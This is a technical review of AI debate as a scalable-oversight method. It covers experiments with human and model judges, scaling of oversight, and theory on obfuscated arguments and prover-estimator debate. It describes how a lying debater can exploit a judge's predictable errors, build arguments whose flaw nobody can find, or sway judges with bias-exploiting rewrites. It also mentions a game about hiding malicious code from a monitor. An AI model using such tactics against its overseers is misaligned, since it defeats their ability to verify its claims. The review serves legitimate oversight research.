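Elasky and colleagues measure verdicts by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because a judge can get high accuracy by always giving the more common verdict. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct, approving all of them is 90 percent accurate. Each verdict's F1 score combines the share of solutions given that verdict that deserve it and the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. In this example, the judge who approves everything scores 0.95 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, 0.47.

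| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Verification rate, consultancy | Verification rate, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
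| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, the rate at which the judge approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which it rejected correct ones hardly changed. To expose a wrong solution, a critic might, for example, give the judge an input on which the proposed program fails, and the judge could then work through that input.

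Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In both failures, the critic had almost no such advantage. Second, the judge must check what the critic says. The verification rates in the table, which come from a review of transcripts, are the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had worked something out for itself. In both failures, this rate fell once a critic joined, because the judge tended to summarize the disagreement instead of resolving it.

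Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before relying on a protocol. A team could give the critic and the judge the same set of solutions with known answers, compare their scores, and then read some of the judge's verdicts. In the successful pairings, debate raised the judge only to about the critic's level, within three points of the critic's own macro-F1.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. A team that only needs verdicts could therefore ask for one critique and skip the rebuttals. Rebuttals might still matter in training, which the experiment did not include.

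The experiment tested only five pairings, and the three successes involved the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the pattern. A simpler judge prompt cut the 14-point gain on code to 7.3 points, which was still significant. No model was told to defend an answer it thought false, so the experiment covers only honest mistakes. It complements the assigned-side experiments, which study lies, but only those told on request.

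### People as judges

Most of these judges were models, chosen because they are cheap and fast. Two recent experiments recorded people's answers before and after they heard the arguments, so each person's first answer serves as a baseline for direct judging.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o supplied the arguments and could cite reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent across 448 debates and went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent across 448 consultancies.

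Rahman and colleagues also report the consultancy results separately for right and wrong consultants, so an ASD can be estimated. The share of judges who agreed with the consultant rose from about 62 to 84 percent over the conversation when the consultant was right, and from 39 to 63 percent when it was wrong. The consultant was about as persuasive when wrong as when right. If these shares are used as probabilities, the ASD fell from 0.46 before the conversation to 0.29 after it, so consultancy gave honesty a smaller advantage over lying than direct judging would. Debate's 70.1 percent corresponds to an ASD of about 0.85.

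Zhang and colleagues report that in earlier human experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges made many of their errors in consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newer experiment, gave no participant a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, before non-expert human judges. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Across all conditions, 507 judges each judged one case. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain, while accuracy with consultancy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

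Debate raised judges' accuracy by a large amount, but only from below chance to modestly above it. In another condition, judges read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They scored 58.4 percent, with a confidence interval from 49 to 67 percent, so the result could be chance. A debate can evidently weaken a false belief without giving people a reliable understanding of the subject.

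Models judging the same debates showed no consistent benefit. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A protocol's score with a model judge is therefore poor evidence of how it would work with a human judge. Known biases in both human and model judges contribute to the difference.

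### Will the score hold as participants get stronger?

All these figures describe particular participants facing a particular judge. If a protocol is meant for systems more capable than their supervisors, the experimenter also has to measure how the results change as the participants become more capable. The experimenter can do this by keeping the judge fixed, replacing the participants with stronger ones, and seeing whether the advantage of telling the truth grows or shrinks.

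To measure the participants' strength, Khan and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess and are calculated from wins and losses. The judge decided who won each debate. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different methods for selecting or revising arguments. As debaters became more persuasive, their advantage when defending the true answer grew, and so did judge accuracy. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate.

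Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern for debate. On questions with a hidden text, stronger debaters led to somewhat higher accuracy. On the other questions, ratings and accuracies varied little between debaters, so the strong trend in the story experiment may not carry over to other tasks.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues generalize the test to protocols without an opponent. They plot ASD against expected agent score, the average score of an agent that chooses between truth and falsehood according to how much each would score. The parameter β sets how closely the agent follows this incentive. The agent always takes the higher-scoring side when β is 0 and chooses at random when β is very large. In the example with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, an agent with β at 1 would tell the truth four times in seven.

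In their arithmetic experiment, debate had an upward slope in all four versions, which suggests that stronger agents have more reason to be truthful. Propaganda also sloped upward, while the consultancy slopes ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive with no reliable trend. Each slope is based on only five agent set-ups. Part of debate's upward slope also follows from the formulas. When copies of one model debate simultaneously, the judge's probability for the truth determines both ASD and expected agent score, and with this experiment's scoring, both rise as that probability climbs above one half. A tournament between different debaters, like that of Khan and colleagues, gives a more independent measure of strength.

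The judge's strength can change which protocol performs better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two consultants work through their disagreement together. For the weakest judge, the cooperative format did 6.3 percent better than debate on average, but for two stronger judges it did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study the gap between the two sides directly. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehavior, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Every model plays both roles and receives a separate Elo rating for each. The Guard's chance of winning is

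1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini in that game. With equal ratings the chance is 50 percent. A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then plot each game rating against the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. They expect each curve to be flat while a model is too weak to play the game, rise once it can, and level off when more ability no longer helps. If the Houdini's curve rises faster than the Guard's, oversight will get harder as both improve.

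In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four datasets. On the dataset about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with general ability and the debaters' rating stayed flat. Two other datasets gave similar results, and on the fourth both ratings were mostly flat. In a game about hiding malicious functions in code, general ability helped the attacker much more than the defender.

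The flat line for debaters is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen if a strong liar faced a weaker honest opponent. Engels and colleagues expected the flat line from the adversarial format, because a more capable model that argues both sides makes a better case for the truth as well as a better case against it.

Engels and colleagues also estimate how well oversight would work across a gap of 400 points in general ability, allowing a chain of intermediate models in which each supervises the next. Debate has the highest estimated success rate at 51.7 percent, compared with 9.4 to 13.5 percent for the other three games. But a judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right half the time, so debate's rate is barely better than guessing, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The models in the study spanned only 274 points, so these estimates extend the fitted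 lines beyond the gap between any pair they tested.

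## How reliable must the judge be?

The theorems about debate assume a judge who answers every leaf question correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and how much harm a mistake does depends mainly on whether a participant can foresee it. Asking again will usually correct a random error, but a handful of predictable errors can reverse every verdict.

### The judge as an oracle

Theorists model the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer in a single step. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 model, Alice, Bob and the judge can all query the same oracle. A person answers the judge's queries, while Alice and Bob make theirs by predicting what that person would say.

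The oracle also defines what counts as a right verdict. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the goal as giving a model the same incentives that unlimited human judgment would give it. A protocol meets that goal if its verdict matches the one the judge would reach by answering every question in the argument herself. The theorems therefore show how to save the judge time without adding errors, but not how to correct errors she would make on her own.

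In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of the caffeine review, Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. Suppose the study is sound, but three quarters of raters misunderstand its statistics and think they see a clear flaw. If Bob disputes Alice's prediction, the raters' answers confirm it, so she wins and the review omits a good study.

### Ten misread receipts

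The receipts in the charity's ledger add up to $84,010, and Alice claims $84,310. Suppose the judge misreads ten of the 1,024 receipts, or about 1 percent. On each of the ten, she reads a handwritten 1 as a 4, which makes the amount $30 too high, and she makes the same mistake every time she looks. Anyone who tested her on randomly chosen receipts would find her 99 percent accurate.

Alice knows about the handwriting. She adds $30 to her figure for each of the ten receipts, which accounts for the extra $300, and gives the true amount for all the others. Bob follows a false figure through ten rounds, as he should, and arrives at one of the ten. The judge reads the amount Alice gave and rules in her favor. If Bob followed a true figure instead, he would arrive at a receipt that the judge reads correctly and would still lose, so he has no winning strategy.

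Bob can use the same ten receipts to defeat Alice when she honestly claims the true total. If he knows about the handwriting, he steers the dispute to one of those receipts. The judge reads $45 instead of the correct $15 and rejects Alice's claim. So a dishonest participant who knows which receipts the judge misreads can win whether making a claim or disputing one, even though the judge reads 99 percent of receipts correctly.

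Random errors do much less damage. Suppose the judge has a 1 percent chance of misreading a receipt each time she looks, independent of her other readings. Alice cannot predict when this will happen, so wherever the dispute ends, the judge has a 99 percent chance of reading the receipt correctly. If she reads it three times and goes by the majority, she will be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. If each person makes the same errors every time, asking several people can still help, as long as their errors differ. If one person in ten misreads the handwriting, a majority of five independent readers will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

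Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 proof allows for random judgments, provided that small shifts in the judge's answers cannot add up to a large change in the result. They leave open whether debate can work when the judge is always wrong on some questions.

The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, addresses that problem. It replaces the perfect judge with one who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. That fraction could be measured over either of two distributions. The natural distribution consists of the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution consists of the leaf questions that debates reach once the debaters have learned to play well. Trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions that make up a tiny part of the natural distribution,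 and the judge could be wrong about most of these while still being wrong on at most ε of the natural distribution. In the ledger, the natural distribution covers all 1,024 receipts, but once Bob knows about the handwriting, the induced one covers only ten.

### Guarantees that hold for any judge

A result about interactive proofs relativises if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle computes. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 claim by AISI's alignment team that a result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reason is that leaf questions need human judgment, and nobody can write that judgment as a program, so a guarantee that depended on the details of such a program would be useless.

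The ledger protocol relativises. Halving the entries works the same way whatever the receipts contain, and the last step could be any question the judge can answer, such as whether a study has a clear flaw.

Some of the strongest results about interactive proofs do not relativise. One is the classical theorem that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a single prover. Another, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is the PCP theorem, which lets a verifier test a specially encoded proof by reading only three randomly chosen bits.

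The single-prover theorem relies on turning logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas also work for numbers other than 0 and 1, so the verifier can pick a random number from a large set and test the prover's claims about the formula at that point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim will almost certainly fail the test.

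This technique fails if part of the formula is a question to a person. Suppose 0 stands for one study and 1 for another. A reviewer can say whether either study has a flaw, but no study corresponds to 17, so she can't answer for that number. Debate avoids this problem because Alice and Bob ask the judge only ordinary questions. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt the arithmetic methods to human judgment, because that would essentially require reading the code that implements the judgment. A language model judge does have code, so the methods might apply in principle, but they would prove only what the model would answer.

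Chen and colleagues report a proof that no single-prover method can relativise for every computation. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all. They avoid this by requiring that the result stay the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. They consider this a natural requirement for human judgment, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few changed answers would overturn doesn't mean much.

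A guarantee that relativises can still guarantee the wrong answer. The proof for the ledger protocol also applies to the judge who misreads ten receipts. If she read all 1,024 herself, she would get $84,310, so the protocol guarantees that total.

### What sways judges

Experiments have found that several features of an argument sway judges whether or not it is right. For debate, it matters whether these experiments let an opponent reply, because Bob's job is to expose such tricks.

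*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on debates about detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. For each of four stories, a model wrote an ordinary six-turn debate, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a particular weakness in the judge. Some rewrites were meant to anchor the judge on information introduced early, while others added length, logical fallacies or jargon. The model rewrote the true accusation as often as the false one.

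369 people each judged one debate, with a bonus for naming the culprit. The rewriting moved their verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because the judges had to spend a minimum time on each turn, and Liu and colleagues excluded people who read too fast or failed questions about the story.

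The opponent in these debates could not respond to the manipulation, because Liu and colleagues copied its turns unchanged from the original debate. If Alice's new argument misrepresented Bob's position, Bob never pointed that out. They also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it. That selection probably made the average effect larger, and a live opponent might have made it smaller. But a debater trained against human judges might find techniques that work better than these four.

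*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion without an opponent. AI systems and human persuaders held text conversations with members of the public about ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than these debaters did.

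The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached the debaters and limited an AI system to human message lengths and writing speeds. The unrestricted AI systems still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted one had no advantage. Confident wording doesn't explain the difference, since the AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the humans, although they also hedged less.

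The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The experiment doesn't measure how often a judge would reach a wrong verdict, because these conversations resemble consultancy and opinions about policy have no answer key. It does suggest how much work Bob would have to do if the judge couldn't pick out the false claims herself. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a Bob limited to a few short replies could answer only some of them.

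Model judges have biases that vary from model to model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs of responses, including pairs in which one response contained extra filler. Three models tended to favor the longer response, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly favored the shorter response at −0.12. When the longer response was better because the other had been cut short, all five usually chose it. A team therefore has to test the model it plans to use, since another model may have the opposite bias. The judges compared finished responses that were not written in reply to each other.

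*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) did use debates, and found that a model judge's prior beliefs played a significant role on subjective questions. Its design could not measure whether the verdicts were correct. None of these four experiments let a live opponent expose a trick on a question with a known answer. An experiment that did would show most directly how far debate protects a judge from manipulation.

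### Remedies for judge error

Some leaf questions don't need a judge. In their 2024 experiments with hidden texts, Kenton and colleagues used a program to verify quotations, as Khan and colleagues did. The judge therefore can't make a mistake about whether a quotation is genuine. But the program cannot check whether a genuine quotation is misleading, as Alice's quotation about the lock was in the online shop. The program was part of the set-up for these tasks, so the published comparisons don't show how much accuracy it added.

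Changing the judge's instructions has had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues found that giving model judges worked examples, having them reason step by step, or showing them the two answers in both orders made little difference to their accuracy. In *Judging the Judges*, step-by-step reasoning was the best single remedy for three models on one test set. Swapping the order of the answers, a common precaution against position bias, lowered three models' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points on pairs designed to mislead them.

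For human judges, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works if different wordings or different people produce different errors. A panel offers less protection against manipulation that affects everyone in the same way, and can even amplify its effect. Suppose 55 percent of people would judge a certain debate correctly, and manipulation lowers that share by the 8.6 points Liu and colleagues measured, to 46.4 percent. A majority vote of 101 independent judges would be right 84 percent of the time without the manipulation, but only 23 percent of the time with it.

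Training the judge is a more ambitious remedy, but there is little evidence for it so far. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are better at answering questions directly than at judging debates because their training contains far more question answering, and they propose training judges on debates. They mention promising results from an earlier project by Radhakrishnan on questions about stories, but that project also trained the debaters, so its results don't show how much training the judge helped.

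Limiting how much each participant may write is simpler. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, a limit on length and speed removed the AI system's advantage over coached experts. The experiment didn't test whether shorter arguments help people tell true claims from false ones.

The rules of debate can also allow for errors that the judge will never correct. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule called Bob rejection, which lets Bob reject the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions and substitute any answers he likes. If ε is 1 percent of this ledger's receipts, Bob can supply the true amounts for the ten that the judge misreads, and Alice's false total then fails.

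This protection also limits what an honest Alice can prove. A dishonest Bob could change a single receipt and defeat her true total, so she can no longer establish an exact figure. She can still make a weaker claim. If no receipt exceeds $500, rewriting ten as zero removes at most $5,000, so she can safely claim a total of at least $79,000. According to the post, if the participants have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors.

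A list of all the questions Bob rejects could be impossibly long, so the post suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Testing the copy on random questions would show whether it rejects too many. A comment under the post points out that Bob chooses what to reject after he has seen the main question, and the questions relevant to it may be a tiny share of the distribution. If ε is 1 percent and the distribution is a million receipts from many charities, Bob can reject 10,000 of them, enough to cover every receipt in this ledger.

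The value of ε is also hard to choose, since many questions that need human judgment have no answer key. One commenter under the post suggests having larger teams with more expertise and time answer some of the questions, and comparing the results. The commenter's other option is to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little, though they concede that this sets ε by what is competitive rather than by what is safe.

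### Reporting the judge's error rate

A report on a judge should give two error rates, one on random leaf questions and one on leaf questions that a participant selected in order to win. To measure the first, a team can draw leaf questions at random, have experts with ample time establish the answers, and compare the judge's answers with theirs. To measure the second, the team can run debates in which one side tries to win dishonestly, collect the leaf questions where those debates end, and have the experts check the judge's answers in the same way.

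Suppose the judge gets 10 of 1,000 random questions wrong (1 percent) and 60 of 200 selected ones (30 percent). If each debate ends in one leaf question, the 30 percent rate better predicts how often a dishonest participant will win. Even if she made no errors on the 200 selected questions, her true error rate on such questions could be as high as about 1.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

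The selected rate also depends on who selects the questions. A model that has trained against the judge for thousands of debates may find many more of her weaknesses than one that has not. Anyone reporting the rate should therefore state how much practice the dishonest side had with this judge and whether its opponent could reply. They should also separate the false claims she accepted when Alice chose the question from the true claims she rejected when Bob chose it.

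Finally, the team should retest her on each question she got wrong, and then try it on other judges. If she gets it right on most later attempts, repetition can correct the error. If she keeps getting it wrong but most other judges get it right, a panel can correct it. If most of them make the same mistake, neither remedy will work, and the rules have to keep participants from exploiting it.

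## Can a liar win with arguments nobody can refute?

Even a judge who never makes a mistake can rule only on the leaf question that reaches her, so somebody has to steer the dispute to the question that contains the error. With the charity's ledger, Bob could do that by adding up receipts, which took no more work than Alice needed to find the total. On other questions, Alice can take minutes to write a false argument whose flaw no computer could find in a reasonable time.

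The criterion is how much computation an honest participant needs to beat a dishonest one. Theorists compare that amount either with the computation needed to answer the question without convincing anyone, or with the computation the liar uses. A protocol fails if the honest participant needs exponentially more than either. The theorem that optimal debate can settle any problem in PSPACE doesn't rule out this failure, because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computation.

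### A factor nobody can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a challenge. It is the product of two secret primes. A standard calculation, the Miller–Rabin test, quickly shows that the number is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the whole numbers from 2 up to the square root into two halves and states, for each half, that it contains no factor. Bob has run the test and knows that one of the two statements is false. He can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factor lies, so he guesses. Alice splits that half in the same way, and he guesses again. After about 1,024 guesses one number is left, and the chance that it is the factor is about 1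 in 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

Neither Alice nor Bob knows where the factor is. An argument is obfuscated when it is known to contain a flaw that neither side has enough computation to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use factoring to show that such arguments defeat ordinary recursive debate, in which Bob picks the sub-claim to dispute next.

The example comes from *Debate update* by Barnes and Christiano, who identified the problem in 2020 while testing debate with people. They point out that the judge can't simply side with whoever says there is a flaw somewhere. Suppose the honest participant argues that RSA-2048 is composite, by proving that the primality test is reliable. The liar can reply that a step in the proof must be wrong, though he can't say which. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side calls sound and the other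 says contains an error it can't find. Any step she checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly correct even if it isn't.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. An honest participant could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. The judge could then count a failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof without counting a failure to find a factor as evidence for Alice's claim. They worry more about cases where the honest and dishonest arguments look alike.

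### What the human debates showed

In the experiments, people debated physics problems before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules to stop simpler tricks. For example, they made both sides state explicit claims that the other could dispute, to stop debaters from evading questions. Obfuscated arguments still worked after all of these changes. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to construct one for every physics problem they studied, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

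The recipe starts with an answer to defend, true or not. The debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these two claims in the same way. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has plausible false statements to build on, but doesn't know which statements are false.

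A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". If A is false, her first assertion is false, but the second is true because in logic a false statement implies anything. If A is true, only the second assertion is false. So exactly one of them is false, and anyone who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which one. She can then defend A by picking another uncertain statement B and asserting both "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A is true". If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and if A is true, both are true. After ten rounds of splitting every assertion this way, she has 1,024 assertions, and only one is false.

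Honest arguments in these debates were also long, and many of their steps had to be right for the conclusion to hold. Two of them had more than 20 statements each even when only partly written out. In one, the two sides' answers to the final questions differed by at most about 4 percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater. Even if each step in an argument is independently 99 percent likely to be right, an argument that needs 100 steps has only a 37 percent chance of having them all right.

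Barnes and Christiano give example arguments but don't report how often liars won. According to a reply under their post, they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Barnes later wrote that the recipe may not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters might have done better with arguments that used more independent lines of evidence. The experiments therefore show that people can build such arguments for at least one kind of problem, but not how often trained AI systems would do so.

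If the problem is general, debate loses much of the power that the PSPACE theorem implied. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with debaters limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are claims with a polynomial-length proof that a randomized checker can verify in polynomial time. The debaters could no longer establish a claim by exploring a small part of an enormous argument.

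### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, works within that limit. Suppose the full argument takes T steps, each simple enough for a person to check. Alice must write down every step. Bob reads them all, names one he says is wrong, and lists the earlier steps it depends on. The judge reads only the disputed step and the ones Bob listed. If the disputed step follows from the others, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

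An obfuscated argument no longer helps Alice, because the flaw has to be in a line she wrote, and Bob can find it by checking every line. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime because no smaller number divides it, she would have to write out roughly 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions, which is impossible. The honest argument that RSA-2048 is composite is short enough to write out in full, because it needs only one run of the test and a proof that the test works.

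Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that even against a liar with unlimited computation, the honest participant needs computation proportional only to T log T, which grows slightly faster than the argument's length, T. The term "doubly efficient" means that both the honest participant and the judge can work within modest limits.

If the steps involve human judgments that vary from person to person, the proof also requires that when the probability of each judgment shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by less than Kδ. The protocol takes the number K as given, and the honest side's work grows with K². If 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, a few wrong answers hardly affect the percentage who said yes, so K is small for that percentage. But a single wrong answer changes whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, so K is very large for that question, which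 Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider almost meaningless to ask of human answers.

This works only if a complete argument exists and Alice can write it. For the online shop's code, she would have to document why every part of the change works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. An argument that splits each claim into 99 sub-claims, three levels deep, has 970,299 leaf questions. An AI system might manage that many, but ten levels would produce about 9 × 10¹⁹. Bob must also be able to predict accurately what the judge would say about any step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the models' abilities.

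Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in any reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from concepts and instincts built up over years of experience. If AI systems know things in the same way, doubly-efficient debate can't elicit that knowledge.

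### Making Alice find Bob's errors

Prover-estimator debate still follows a short path through a large argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Instead, he estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice earns points only if she can show that his estimates are wrong.

In the 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then produces "yes" with the probability Bob gave, and Alice earns a small starting reward if the draw matches her answer.
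2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. A random draw from these probabilities produces a set of answers, and an agreed rule turns the answers into a verdict on the current claim.
4. Alice gains if this verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. If she said "about right", she neither gains nor loses.
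5. Alice chooses one sub-claim for the next round. In the last round, the judge answers the leaf question, and her answer takes the place of the random draw.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. The stakes grow each round, so the judge's final answer counts the most.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten sub-claims. Exactly one of them is false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that the main claim has no chance of being true and that one of the sub-claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. His estimates are consistent with each other, and they give each sub-claim a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks a sub-claim and says that 90 percent is too low, the judge finds it true nine times in ten, and she gains 0.1 each time. One time in ten the judge finds it false, and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, and the same is true if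 she says that 90 percent is too high.

If Alice splits her chosen sub-claim in the same way instead of going to the judge, Bob can spread his doubt over the new sub-claims, and his estimate for most of them will be off by at most 1/100. The same applies in the factoring example, where Bob only has to know that a factor exists and spread his doubt over the intervals. Alice would gain if she could tell where the flaw was, but a Bob with the same abilities could also tell, and would give that sub-claim a low probability.

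The proof turns this into a general bound. Let ρ be a limit on how sensitive Alice's argument may be to errors, and d the number of times she splits a claim. Against any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most

(fraction of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small allowance that Bob can reduce by using more computation. An honest Alice with a suitable argument averages at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, that is 1/256. An Alice who is right on only 60 percent of questions gets at most 60 percent of 1/256, plus η, so the truth pays better as long as η is small enough.

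To show that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one who gives every combination of answers the same probability. They look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that distinguishes his estimates from the true answers, and adjust the estimates to make the test less effective. They prove that after a limited number of adjustments no such test remains. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a Bob of limited size exists, and training would have to find him some other way.

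The size of this Bob, measured in calls to Alice's abilities, grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q). Going from ten sub-claims to eleven therefore multiplies the bound by almost nine. With 99 sub-claims, the factor 2^(3q) alone has 90 digits, so the theorem is useful only for arguments that split each claim into a few parts. A simpler Bob may do just as well in many cases, as he does when one sub-claim in ten is false, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

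The protocol also depends on Alice and Bob having the same knowledge. In the comments on the protocol's announcement, Irving writes that if Alice is a model stronger than Bob or very different from him, she could find arguments that he can't defend against.

### The price of rejecting fragile arguments

An honest Alice can run into the same defense. Suppose her claim is true and requires ten sub-claims to hold, which they all do. Bob can lie by saying that her claim is certainly false because one of the ten is wrong, though he doesn't know which. He then gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true, which is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice's argument has three levels like this, he can lie completely about the main claim and be off by only 0.1 percentage points on the leaf question that the judge answers. Alice would gain 0.001 for exposing him, hardly more than the zero that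 a liar averages.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. Suppose someone changes the answers to the sub-claims at random, in any pattern, so that each answer changes with probability at most ε. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε. The argument with ten necessary sub-claims is not ρ-stable for any ρ below 10, because making one randomly chosen sub-claim false changes each answer with probability 1/10 but always overturns the conclusion. For a large majority of scientific papers, ρ can be as low as 4.

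The definition limits changes in the overall probability of each sub-claim. An earlier preprint used conditional probabilities (the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to others), which led to an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error for the revised version of July 2026.

An honest Alice can lose with an argument that is correct but fragile, so instability weakens completeness. It doesn't affect soundness, because the proof that Bob can hold down a liar's payoff doesn't assume the liar's argument is stable. Alice needs only one stable argument, even if all her others are fragile. If she has none, the protocol rejects her claim, because it can't distinguish a true claim with a fragile argument from a false claim.

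Barnes doesn't think this solves the problem she and Christiano described. In a comment under the announcement, she writes that the protocol fails on their original examples. They had always seen the difficulty as accepting honest arguments, since anyone can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She adds that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Her objection is consistent with the theorem, which protects the judge from the liar but doesn't help an honest physicist whose only argument is long and fails if one step is wrong.

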